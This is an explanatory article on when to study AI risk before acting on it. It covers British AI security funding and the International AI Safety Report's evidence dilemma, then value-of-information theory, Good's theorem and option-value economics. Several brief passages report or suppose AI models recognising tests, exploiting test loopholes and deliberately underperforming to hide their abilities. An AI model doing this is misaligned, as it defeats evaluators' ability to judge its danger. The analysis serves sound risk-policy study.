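# When reducing uncertainty about AI risk should come before acting on it

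## What does it mean to study AI risk before acting on it?

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence, whether accidental or intended. Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that specialists still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A government or funder worried about a danger from AI can pay people to find out how large it is, or pay people to reduce it without finding out first. Money and staff are limited, so it has to decide which comes first. This is an old problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain.

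In October 2026 the British government drew up a spending plan that funded both the study of AI risk and action against it. Four security programmes received £415 million between them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The cyber measures included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. The largest programme was a £165 million initiative on AI and biological threats, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). The plan also raised the funding of the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies what advanced AI can do. Spending on cyber defence buys some protection even if the danger turns out smaller than ministers fear. Measuring AI models protects nobody directly, but it may show that further money should go to biosecurity instead of cyber defence, or to neither.

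### Measuring a danger and reducing it

Risk research aims to find out how likely or how severe a harm is. Direct mitigation is work, or a rule, that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The distinction depends on purpose, so a scientist who invents a better way to stop a chatbot from helping a poisoner is doing mitigation, even though her work is research in the ordinary sense. An official who asks companies about their near misses is doing risk research.

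*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the standard survey of the field, similarly separates identifying and analysing risks from mitigating them. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the report, which assesses general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Identifying and analysing risks includes forecasting and threat modelling, in which analysts work out step by step how a harm could come about. Mitigation includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who may use it. The report describes the whole process as a cycle, so study does not simply precede action.

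Some work both measures a risk and protects against it. Before releasing a model, a company can test how well it performs tasks that would matter to someone building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The test also offers protection once the company ties a decision to the result, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their testers could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, but the companies treated the failure to rule it out as reason enough to act. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same test results would not have led them to add the safeguards.

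How much protection such testing gives depends on how good the tests are. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability. A model that passes may therefore still be dangerous, and a funder who pays for testing as a safeguard gets less protection than the scores suggest.

### Three ways to order the work

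Suppose a crack appears in the outside wall of a house. The plaster may have shrunk, which is harmless, or the foundations may be sinking. The owner can fix a gauge across the crack and read it for a year before spending anything more. She can hire a builder this month to pour new concrete under the foundations. Or she can read the gauge while she props up the wall and repairs a leaking drain that might be washing away the soil.

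These are the three orders at issue for AI as well: study first, act at once, or do both.

| Order | The cracked wall | A danger from AI | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study first | Read the gauge for a year, then decide | Fund tests and forecasts, then legislate on the results | The harm arrives before the answer |
| Act at once | Pour new foundations now | Impose safeguards or limits now | The remedy proves needless, or fails, and is hard to withdraw |
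| Do both | Prop the wall and keep reading | Start with modest safeguards, keep testing, then tighten or relax them | The owner pays for both, and nobody ever revisits the stopgap |

Studying a risk while also acting on it has drawbacks, though politicians tend to favour it. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and urged countries to build up their defences, while also insisting on the best testing in the world (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Doing both requires a stopgap that is cheap and does some good, and for some dangers none exists. The stopgap can also spoil the study. A propped wall moves less than an unpropped one, so the owner learns less about the ground from the gauge. Similarly, a safeguard that blocks most misuse of an AI model also hides how much misuse there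 would have been without it.

Studying AI risk first differs from doing nothing only if somebody intends to act on the answer. The two can look the same from outside for years, which is one reason people dispute the demand for more evidence before regulating AI.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

An insurer with records of thousands of brick houses on clay soil can say roughly how often a crack like this one means trouble, even though it can't know what will happen to this particular house. Suppose instead that the builder used a new material on ground nobody has surveyed, and engineers disagree about how the material fails. Any estimate of the chance of collapse would then depend mostly on which engineer gave it.

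In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Analysts now speak of "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the problem, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Much of what is called "AI risk" is uncertainty in Knight's sense. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives cyberattacks as an example. People may know that AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across a whole economy.

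Some dangers from AI are better understood than others. Bengio and colleagues now regard the evidence on fake media and software vulnerabilities as robust. To study dangers that may come with future abilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Disagreement is widest over outright catastrophe, and published estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude. When Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger agreed and put the risk above 10 per cent. Narayan said he took such warnings seriously, but Ahmed reported that he also thought it took some severe leaps of logic to get from present dangers to an existential one, and that he worried more about cyberattacks.

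This affects whether to study a risk before acting on it, because the value of a study is easiest to judge when the odds are known. The owner of the brick house can work out in advance how much a year of steady readings should reassure her. Under deep uncertainty, people may disagree about what the result means as much as they disagreed about the danger. Suppose a model shows no dangerous abilities in any test. One expert concludes that it is safe, and another that it recognised the tests and hid its abilities. More tests of the same kind will not settle their disagreement, but a better way of detecting hidden abilities might.

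### What nobody can take back

A choice or an event is irreversible when nobody can undo it later without giving up too much. The definition needs that limit because people can reverse almost anything short of death if they are willing to give up enough. The owner can take down her props in an afternoon. She could in principle dig out the new concrete too, but pouring it counts as irreversible because she never will.

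The clearest case in AI for studying risk before acting is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it out of the company's sight. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily, though they also see benefits for research and for people with few resources. Wrongly withholding the weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because the company can still publish them next year, with a year of those benefits lost. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the need for stronger safeguards on "irreversible release" among the gaps in the country's approach to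 AI.

Caution can also be hard to reverse, because rules are hard to remove. Companies build their products around them, officials make careers of enforcing them, and a legislature that has spent years on a law is seldom quick to replace it.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", and in places the report warns of harmful ones. But waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves the dilemma unresolved.

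The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), already contained a version of this idea: governments would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, warned more bluntly in its *Preliminary Report* that governments may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed.

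Some governments already have rules that are a good example of premature action. These rules apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. That amount was a reasonable proxy for ability while developers improved models mainly through bigger training runs. Then developers found that they could also improve performance by letting a model use more computing power when answering. A model can now become more capable without getting any closer to the threshold, so Bengio and colleagues question how well such thresholds will keep working.

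Evidence about AI risk arrives slowly, for reasons that money alone will not remove. Some harms appear only once a model is in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. AI companies hold other evidence internally, including what data they used, what went wrong in development and how their unreleased models perform. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

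The best AI systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to issue an update to the first edition of their annual summary of the evidence because one report a year could not capture the pace of change. The second edition is now dated too. Using evidence published before December 2025, it reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By the time a careful two-year study of today's models came out, few people would still be using them.

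The dilemma describes the problem fairly, but it is an incomplete guide to choosing. It sets acting too early against waiting for conclusive proof, while most real decisions fall somewhere between, with some evidence now and somewhat better evidence in a year. It also treats all actions alike, although a reporting requirement that lapses after two years is far easier to abandon than a permanent ban. And it leaves out how likely the harm is, how long the study would take and how burdensome the remedy would be. Once these are considered, studying first is sometimes clearly right and sometimes clearly wrong, depending on four factors.

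1. Whether a finding would change the decision. If the owner means to pour new foundations whatever the gauge shows, the gauge is worthless to her, however accurate it is. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better one can expect a decision to turn out if one learns something before making it. When no possible result would alter the choice, that value is zero.
2. How fast the finding would come. It has to arrive while the choice is still open and while it still describes the systems in use, which for AI may mean within months.
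3. What people lose in the meantime. That includes any harm that occurs while the study runs. If the waiting takes the form of keeping a product off the market, it also includes the good the product would have done.
4. What they can undo afterwards. If the owner can remove the remedy cheaply, she risks little by starting before the readings are in. If the harm is permanent and the remedy is not, she has reason to start even on weak evidence. The hardest cases are those in which she could reverse neither the collapse of the wall nor the cost of preventing it.

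## How is the value of studying a risk first calculated?

To calculate the value of information, decision theorists need the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and the loss from each action in each state. Two actions and two states are enough to show the method.

Suppose a danger has a 0.2 probability of being real, and will do 100 units of damage if it is. A safeguard would cut that damage to 20 units, but it costs 15 units whether or not the danger is real. The units could be billions of pounds, or anything else that measures both harm and the cost of preventing it.

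| | Danger is real (0.2) | Danger is not real (0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Mitigate | 35 | 15 | 19 |
| Choose after learning the truth | 35 | 0 | 7 |

With no further information, mitigating is slightly better, with an expected cost of 19 against 20 for doing nothing. Suppose the decision maker could learn whether the danger is real before choosing. There is a one-in-five chance that it is, in which case she would mitigate at a total cost of 35. Otherwise she would do nothing, at no cost. Before she learns the answer, her expected cost is therefore 0.2 × 35, or 7. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 19 − 7, or 12.

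In general, let L(a, w) be the loss from action a in world w, and let E stand for the average over worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Then

EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, w)] − E[minₐ L(a, w)]

In the first term she must choose one action for all possible worlds, while in the second she can choose the action that suits each one. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on Bayesian statistics, credits the definition to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work. No study of the question can be worth more than the EVPI, so a funder can turn down one priced at 13 without reading the proposal.

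A quicker calculation also gives 12. Without information the decision maker mitigates, which is a mistake only if the danger is not real. That mistake has probability 0.8 and wastes 15, so the average loss is 0.8 × 15 = 12. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) interprets EVPI as this average gain from correcting choices that would have turned out wrong.

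### A study that can be wrong

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose the danger has a 0.2 probability of being real, and a study raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it is real and gives the all-clear 80 per cent of the time if it isn't. A true alarm has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a false one has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two are equally likely, so after an alarm the probability that the danger is real is 0.5. After an all-clear it is about 0.06, because the study sometimes misses a real danger.

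| Expected cost | After an alarm (0.32) | After an all-clear (0.68) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 5.9 | 20 |
| Mitigate | 25 | 16.2 | 19 |
| Follow the study | 25 | 5.9 | 12 |

The decision maker should mitigate after an alarm and do nothing after an all-clear, which brings her expected cost down to 12. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is therefore 19 − 12, or 7. If r is the result of the study, the formula is

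EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, w)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, w) | r]]

where the inner average uses the probabilities she would hold after seeing r. The 7 is a gain of 9.6 less a loss of 2.6. The gain comes from worlds in which a correct all-clear saves her a needless safeguard. The loss comes from the 4 per cent of cases in which the study misses a real danger, each of which costs her 65 more than mitigating would have.

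Subtracting the cost of a study from its EVSI gives what Jackson and colleagues call the "expected net benefit of sampling". This study has an EVSI of 7, so if it costs 3, its expected net benefit is 4. A study that was right 90 per cent of the time would have an EVSI of 9.5, so she should pay up to 2.5 more for it.

Jackson and colleagues apply the method to a model of air pollution. Halving traffic emissions would prevent an estimated 375 strokes a year, but the plausible range runs from about 120 to 800. Suppose the policy is worth its cost only if it prevents more than 500. The best estimate then favours leaving traffic alone, but the true number could easily be above 500, so further research has some value. Analysts can also calculate the value of learning one uncertain quantity exactly while the others stay uncertain, which helps a funder choose between studies. In the two-world example,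 suppose the safeguard is equally likely to cut the damage to 0 or only to 40. Learning which would be worth 1.5, compared with 12 for learning whether the danger is real.

### When the same study is worth nothing

The safeguard saves 80 if the danger is real and costs 15 either way, so it is worth adopting once the probability of danger exceeds 15/80, or about 0.19. A study has value only if one of its results could move the decision maker's estimate across that threshold. Someone who starts at 0.2 is very close to it, but other people may start much further away.

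| Starting probability | Choice without the study | Probability after an alarm | Probability after an all-clear | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Mitigate | 0.5 | 0.06 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.6 | Mitigate | 0.86 | 0.27 | 6 | 0 |

A person who puts the probability of danger at 0.6 will mitigate even after an all-clear, because that result lowers the estimate only to 0.27, which is still above the threshold for acting. Someone who starts at 0.02 will do nothing even after an alarm, so neither person has a reason to wait for the study. If the second person says that society needs this study before it acts, she is asking for evidence that, by her own numbers, would not change her decision.

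Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test and follow its result between the two. For the study above, the thresholds are about 0.05 and 0.48 if the study is free, and about 0.15 and 0.28 if it costs 5.

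The zeros in the table apply only to this particular study. Perfect knowledge would still be worth something to both people, and so would a single study that was right more than about 87 per cent of the time for the person at 0.6, or about 92 per cent for the person at 0.02. Two studies of the original quality could also change each person's mind, since a pair of all-clears would bring the first person down to 0.09 and a pair of alarms would bring the second up to 0.25. The pair is worth 2.3 to the first and 0.2 to the second, before subtracting its cost. A funder who judges studies one at a time may therefore reject a research programme that is worth having as a whole. But the pair has this value only if the studies err independently, and repeating a test with the same blind spot adds much less.

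### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of free information can't be negative. His theorem concerns a person who maximises expected utility, meaning that she always picks the action with the best probability-weighted average result. She never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing, and she expects to do better if some possible result would lead her to a better choice.

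The table for the fallible study shows why. Someone who ignores the study has to pick one row, either doing nothing or mitigating, and accept its average, which is 19 at best. Someone who uses it can pick the cheapest entry in each column and average those, which gives 12. Picking column by column cannot come out worse, because she is free to pick the same row every time. Good worked with gains instead of costs. Write f(j, k) for the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of action j once she has seen k. The proof then rests on the inequality

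Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

or, as Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain it, an average of maximums is never lower than the maximum average.

Others had the idea before Good. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces it through Raiffa and Schlaifer and the statistician Leonard Savage to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. He also finds a neglected version in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data.

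The assumptions are demanding. Ahmed and Salow emphasise in *Don't Look Now* that a "free" observation must take no time and forgo no opportunity, as well as cost no money. If the danger can strike during the study, the expected loss must be subtracted from the 7. The observation also must not affect what the decision maker is trying to find out. A laboratory that builds a dangerous virus to learn how it spreads violates that condition.

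The theorem can also fail because of how other people react. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that people can end up worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires information. Suppose the owner of a cracked house has to tell her insurer about any survey of the ground. If the result is bad, the insurer could withdraw cover that she would have kept without the survey. The philosopher Wheeler reports that Bayesians usually answer such exceptions by saying that the information was never really free and that the analyst should include the hidden cost in the problem. This preserves the theorem, but the owner then has one more cost to estimate before she orders the survey.

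Good also assumed precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele show that, under some decision rules, a person who can give only a range of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns what a person expects by her own probabilities, and she can be wrong about how good the study is. Suppose she believes the study has an 80 per cent chance of being right whether or not the danger is real, but it actually always misses a real danger. This could happen if a dangerous AI model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Following the study would then give her an average cost of 22.4, compared with 19 if she mitigated without it.

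Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which someone can foresee that looking will mislead her. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. By glancing at it, she can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Whatever the true position, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look likelier, so she would do better to bet without looking. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether evidence works like this. For most decisions about risk, a test that gives overly favorable results is the more practical worry.

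### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

The two-world example measures harm and prevention in the same units, but nobody agrees on how to convert the harm from a catastrophe that could destroy civilisation into money. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, reports published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that run from $10 billion to infinity. Government economists often convert deaths into money using a "value of a statistical life", which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. Barrett argues that this value may be inappropriate for global catastrophic risks (GCRs) because of their scale.

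He uses cost-effectiveness instead, meaning how far each option lowers the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar spent. His model treats all events above a certain threshold of harm as equally bad. The value of avoiding a catastrophe is then the same for every option, and it drops out when he compares them. Research is worth whatever a funder could spend on it before the research and the chosen remedy together became no better value than the best remedy available without research:

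Value of research = E[cᵇ × (Δpᵃ / Δpᵇ) − cᵃ]

Here c is the cost of the best option, Δp is the amount by which that option lowers the probability of catastrophe, and b and a mark values before and after the research. Suppose the best option today costs $10 billion and removes one unit of risk. If research would reveal an option that removes 1.5 units for the same price, the funder could spend up to $5 billion on finding it.

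Barrett tried the method on three dangers: asteroids that telescopes can see well in advance, dark comets that they may miss until late, and nuclear war. He compared two remedies. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. A year's food for seven billion people, at the 70 cents a day that the world's poorest spend on it, would cost $1.8 trillion.

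| Danger | Annual probability of a global catastrophe | Reduction from asteroid tracking and redirection | Reduction from food stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids | About 1 in 2 million | 10–90% | 10–90% |
| Dark comets | Between 0 and 4 in 300,000 | None | 10–90% |
| Nuclear war | Most likely 1 in 10,000, at most 1 in 1,000 | None | 10–90% |

The asteroid figure is so low because Barrett assumed that astronomers had already found 85 per cent of the large visible objects and that none of those posed a significant threat. He also allowed the asteroid and comet figures to be off by a factor of two either way. A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and worked out which remedy did best in each.

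When Barrett included nuclear war, food stockpiling removed, on average, about two and a half times as much risk per dollar as asteroid tracking and had a 0.8 probability of being the better buy. Perfect information was worth $2 billion. When he left nuclear war out, asteroid tracking removed about twenty times as much risk per dollar as food stockpiling and had a 0.999 probability of being the better buy. The value of perfect information fell to $400 million.

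The inputs for asteroids, comets and the two remedies were the same in both runs. Adding nuclear war changed the answer because it was by far the largest of the three risks and only the food stockpile reduced it. It also had the widest range of estimates, so the favoured remedy had a one-in-five chance of being the wrong one, and research could correct that mistake. More money was at stake too, since the stockpile costs 240 times as much as the tracking. If neither remedy had reduced the risk from nuclear war, adding it would not have affected the comparison. Barrett lists AI among possible global catastrophic risks but leaves it out of the example. Adding it would likewise matter only if the model also contained an option that reduced AI risk.

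The $400 million is harder to interpret. Tracking is almost certain to be the better option, so research could hardly ever change the choice and should be worth very little on the standard definition. Barrett acknowledges that his formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same. His figure probably comes more from that feature of the formula than from better decisions, so a funder shouldn't read it as an ordinary EVPI.

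Barrett calls the example highly idealised and lists many caveats. Its asteroid data were already old, and newer surveys had often lowered the estimates. It ignores pandemics, although stored food might also help in those. The model uses a single threshold for catastrophe, so it doesn't distinguish a terrible event from a worse one, and it leaves out most of the ways one disaster could cause or worsen another. It also assumes that budgets are no constraint, although no single well-funded body exists to minimise these risks. Both dollar figures are for perfect information, which no real research programme would deliver.

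The model also holds the probabilities constant and leaves out timing. Barrett notes that the timing and order of research and remedies could matter a great deal. He suggests that for many risks, including asteroids, acting sooner would presumably prevent more harm over a century than acting later. The two-world calculation also leaves out timing, since its value of 7 depends on no harm occurring before the study is finished.

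## When does delay cost more than the study is worth?

Suppose that the fallible study in the two-world example costs 1 and takes time, and that part of the damage becomes unavoidable while it runs. Let d be the share of the safeguard's 80-unit saving that the decision maker loses by waiting. If she studies first, her expected cost is

13 + 12.8d

The 13 is the 12 she expects to pay when she follows the study, plus 1 for the study itself. The 12.8 is 0.16 × 80, where 0.16 is the probability that the danger is real and the study detects it. Delay hurts her only in that case, because after a false alarm there was no damage to prevent, and if the study misses a real danger, she does nothing no matter how soon the result arrives.

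Acting at once costs 19, so studying first costs less only if d is below about 0.47. If a tenth of the initially avoidable loss became unavoidable each year, waiting four years for this study would still be better for her than acting at once, but waiting five would not.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that one should commit to an irreversible project only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Here the loss is 1 + 12.8d and the information is worth 7, which gives the same threshold.

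She could also start the safeguard on the first day and cancel it if the study gives the all-clear. Let f be the share of the 15-unit bill that she has already spent by then. Doing both costs

13 + 10.2f

where 10.2 is 0.68 × 15, the probability of an all-clear times the full bill. After an alarm she carries on and has lost no time. The formula is slightly harsh on this option, because it gives no credit for any protection that the safeguard provided before she wrongly cancelled it.

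If d and f are both 0.25, studying first costs 16.2, acting at once costs 19, and doing both costs 15.55. Other values of d and f can change the order.

| Situation | d | f | Study first | Do both | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds slowly, safeguard is expensive to start | 0.05 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 19 |
| Both moderate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16.2 | 15.55 | 19 |
| Harm builds fast, safeguard is cheap to start | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 19 |
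| Harm builds fast, most of the bill comes first | 0.6 | 0.65 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 19 |

Once f passes about 0.69, so little of the safeguard's cost remains that she would do better to finish it even after an all-clear, which makes the study worth nothing to her.

Both d and f measure irreversibility. A high d means she can't undo the harm, and a high f means she can't get her money back. Economists developed a separate body of theory for each.

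### Preserving a forest while information arrives

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines projects that destroy something irreplaceable. Claude Henry studied the same kind of project that year. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide again in twenty years. Farming would earn 50 in each period. The standing forest is worth 35 in the first period. In the second it will be worth either 90 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on what biologists find there.

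Preserving the forest for now is worth more than clearing it, because the government will know the forest's value before it has to choose again. Clearing it now and farming earns 100 over the two periods. Preserving it earns 35 in the first period. In the second, the government will keep the forest if it proves to be worth 90, and otherwise clear it and earn 50 from farming. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so waiting is worth 35 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 105. An analyst who used only the forest's average second-period value of 45 would plan to farm in that period, value waiting at 35 + 50 = 85, and clear the forest now.

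The 20 units between 85 and 105 are the quasi-option value, the extra value of a choice that keeps options open while information is still arriving. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the model in general form. Let B₂(0, θ) be the second-period benefit of preservation and B₂(1, θ) that of development, where θ is whatever nobody yet knows. Then

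Quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The value of being able to act on later information can't be negative, for the same reason that free evidence can't hurt in Good's theorem. A government deciding whether to clear a forest gets this value only if it preserves the forest first, because once the land is cleared, new information can't improve the choice. This is the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning strengthens the case against an act that closes off later choices, even for a decision maker who isn't risk-averse.

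An irreversible act can still be the right choice despite this effect. If farming earned 65 in the first period, clearing the forest would be worth 115, and the government should clear it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value* and describe quasi-option value as a kind of tax on development that corrects a careless analysis. An analyst who has already allowed for later learning shouldn't add quasi-option value again as a separate benefit of preservation.

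OECD's *Quasi-option value* reviews the few studies that have measured how large the correction is in practice. In Costa Rica's tropical forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. The correction was large at Clear Lake in Iowa, where researchers asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water now and what they would pay if they could first spend a year learning about the improvement. Giving up that year lowered the value of acting now by more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay.

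Arrow and Fisher's result also assumes that the information arrives while the forest is still standing. Some evidence comes with time alone (learning by waiting), but some comes only from building or using something (learning by doing). Fisher and Hanemann's example of learning by doing is offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. The prospect of learning then favours some development, but only as much as the company needs to get the information. If one well reveals nearly everything, learning is no reason to drill fifty. Fisher and Hanemann think independent research can more often answer questions about environmental harm. For example, biologists can screen a forest's plants for medicines without anyone clearing it.

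### Money and rules that nobody can take back

Irreversible spending, by contrast, is a reason to wait. In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered a firm deciding whether to build a factory that couldn't be used for anything else. Building it now may look profitable on average, but the firm might learn next year that the price of its product has collapsed. Its opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, a right to buy something later at a set price. The firm gives up that option when it invests, so it should count the option's value as part of the factory's cost. Economists call this approach "real options" because it applies the theory of financial options to physical investments.

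Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is formally equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving, including that learning. In the forest example, quasi-option value is 20 and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 5, because waiting is worth 5 more than clearing.

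A safeguard can be an irreversible investment too. A government may require power stations to install equipment that they can't resell, and the money can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be mild. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both kinds of irreversibility in one model. In its example, a policy would cost $2 billion and end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment is expected to do $20 of damage a year, and 2 per cent of the stock decays annually. In ten years everyone will learn whether the annual damage per ton is $10 or $30, which are equally likely.

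Waiting ten years is slightly better than adopting the policy now, even though adopting it now shows a net gain of $0.5 billion in an ordinary cost-benefit test. Adopting now avoids $1.24 billion in damage but gives up $1.33 billion in expected savings, because after ten years the government might not need to spend the money at all. Small changes in the assumptions are enough to make adopting now the better choice.

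| Version of the model | Savings given up by acting now | Damage avoided by acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| Government can recover 90 per cent of the cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |
| Damage per ton will prove to be $0 or $40 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

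A pollutant that lingers makes waiting more harmful, as a higher d does. If the cost of a policy can be recovered, the effect is like that of a low f, because the government can act now and withdraw the policy if later evidence is reassuring.

In the last version, surprisingly, a worse possible outcome strengthens the case for delay. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage proves severe, the government adopts the policy whether it waited or not. Waiting helps only if the damage proves mild, which in this version means zero, so early action would have been a waste. But Pindyck widened the range of possible damage while keeping the average at $20. If someone learns that the worst case is worse than she thought and the best case is no better, her average rises too, and the principle is no reason for her to wait.

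Rules can be as hard to reverse as spent money is to recover. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims counts both political inflexibility and sunk costs as sources of economic irreversibility, and notes that this irreversibility often outweighs the environmental kind. The risk of irreversible harm may therefore not be enough on its own to justify early regulation.

### When the prospect of learning favours caution

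People often say that a government should be careful now because it will know more later. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) worked out when this is true by comparing two people who face the same uncertainty today, one of whom will get better information before her next decision.

Suppose a choice is all-or-nothing, and one option is final while the other leaves both open. If waiting is best for someone who expects poor information, it is also best for someone who expects good information, because better information can only raise the value of the option that leaves room to use it. Deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights is close to this case if keeping them private for a year does no lasting harm. When waiting also closes off choices, as when damage builds up during a study, this reasoning is no longer enough to decide.

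Choosing how much to do is less straightforward. Epstein's theorem uses a function J(x, ξ), the best expected result available after choosing x today and later holding beliefs ξ. If the value of a little more x is a convex (upward-curving) function of those beliefs, better information later makes a larger x optimal today. If that value is concave in the beliefs, better information makes a smaller x optimal. If it is neither, better information can raise or lower the optimal x.

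He applied this to a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. The better the information she expects, the less land she should pave now. The information affects her first decision only if some possible findings, but not all, would make her wish she had kept more farmland.

In Epstein's model of saving, the prospect of better information can make a person save more or less, depending on her attitude to risk. She divides her wealth among three periods, and before the second she learns something about the return on her investments. She can't undo what she spends in the first period, so she might save more in order to use what she learns. But better information also makes her future more comfortable on average, so she might save less. She saves more if her relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly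 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar divide for a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption over time. They contrast "learn then act" with "act then learn". If scientists will soon know more, society can respond better later, which reduces the need for sacrifice today. But its future exposure will then vary with what they find, and a prudent society prepares for that variability by consuming less now.

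For some common types of preferences and risks, the second effect outweighs the first when "prudence" is more than twice risk aversion. If v is the utility of consumption, prudence is −v‴/v″ and risk aversion is −v″/v′. With constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption x, these equal (γ + 1)/x and γ/x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

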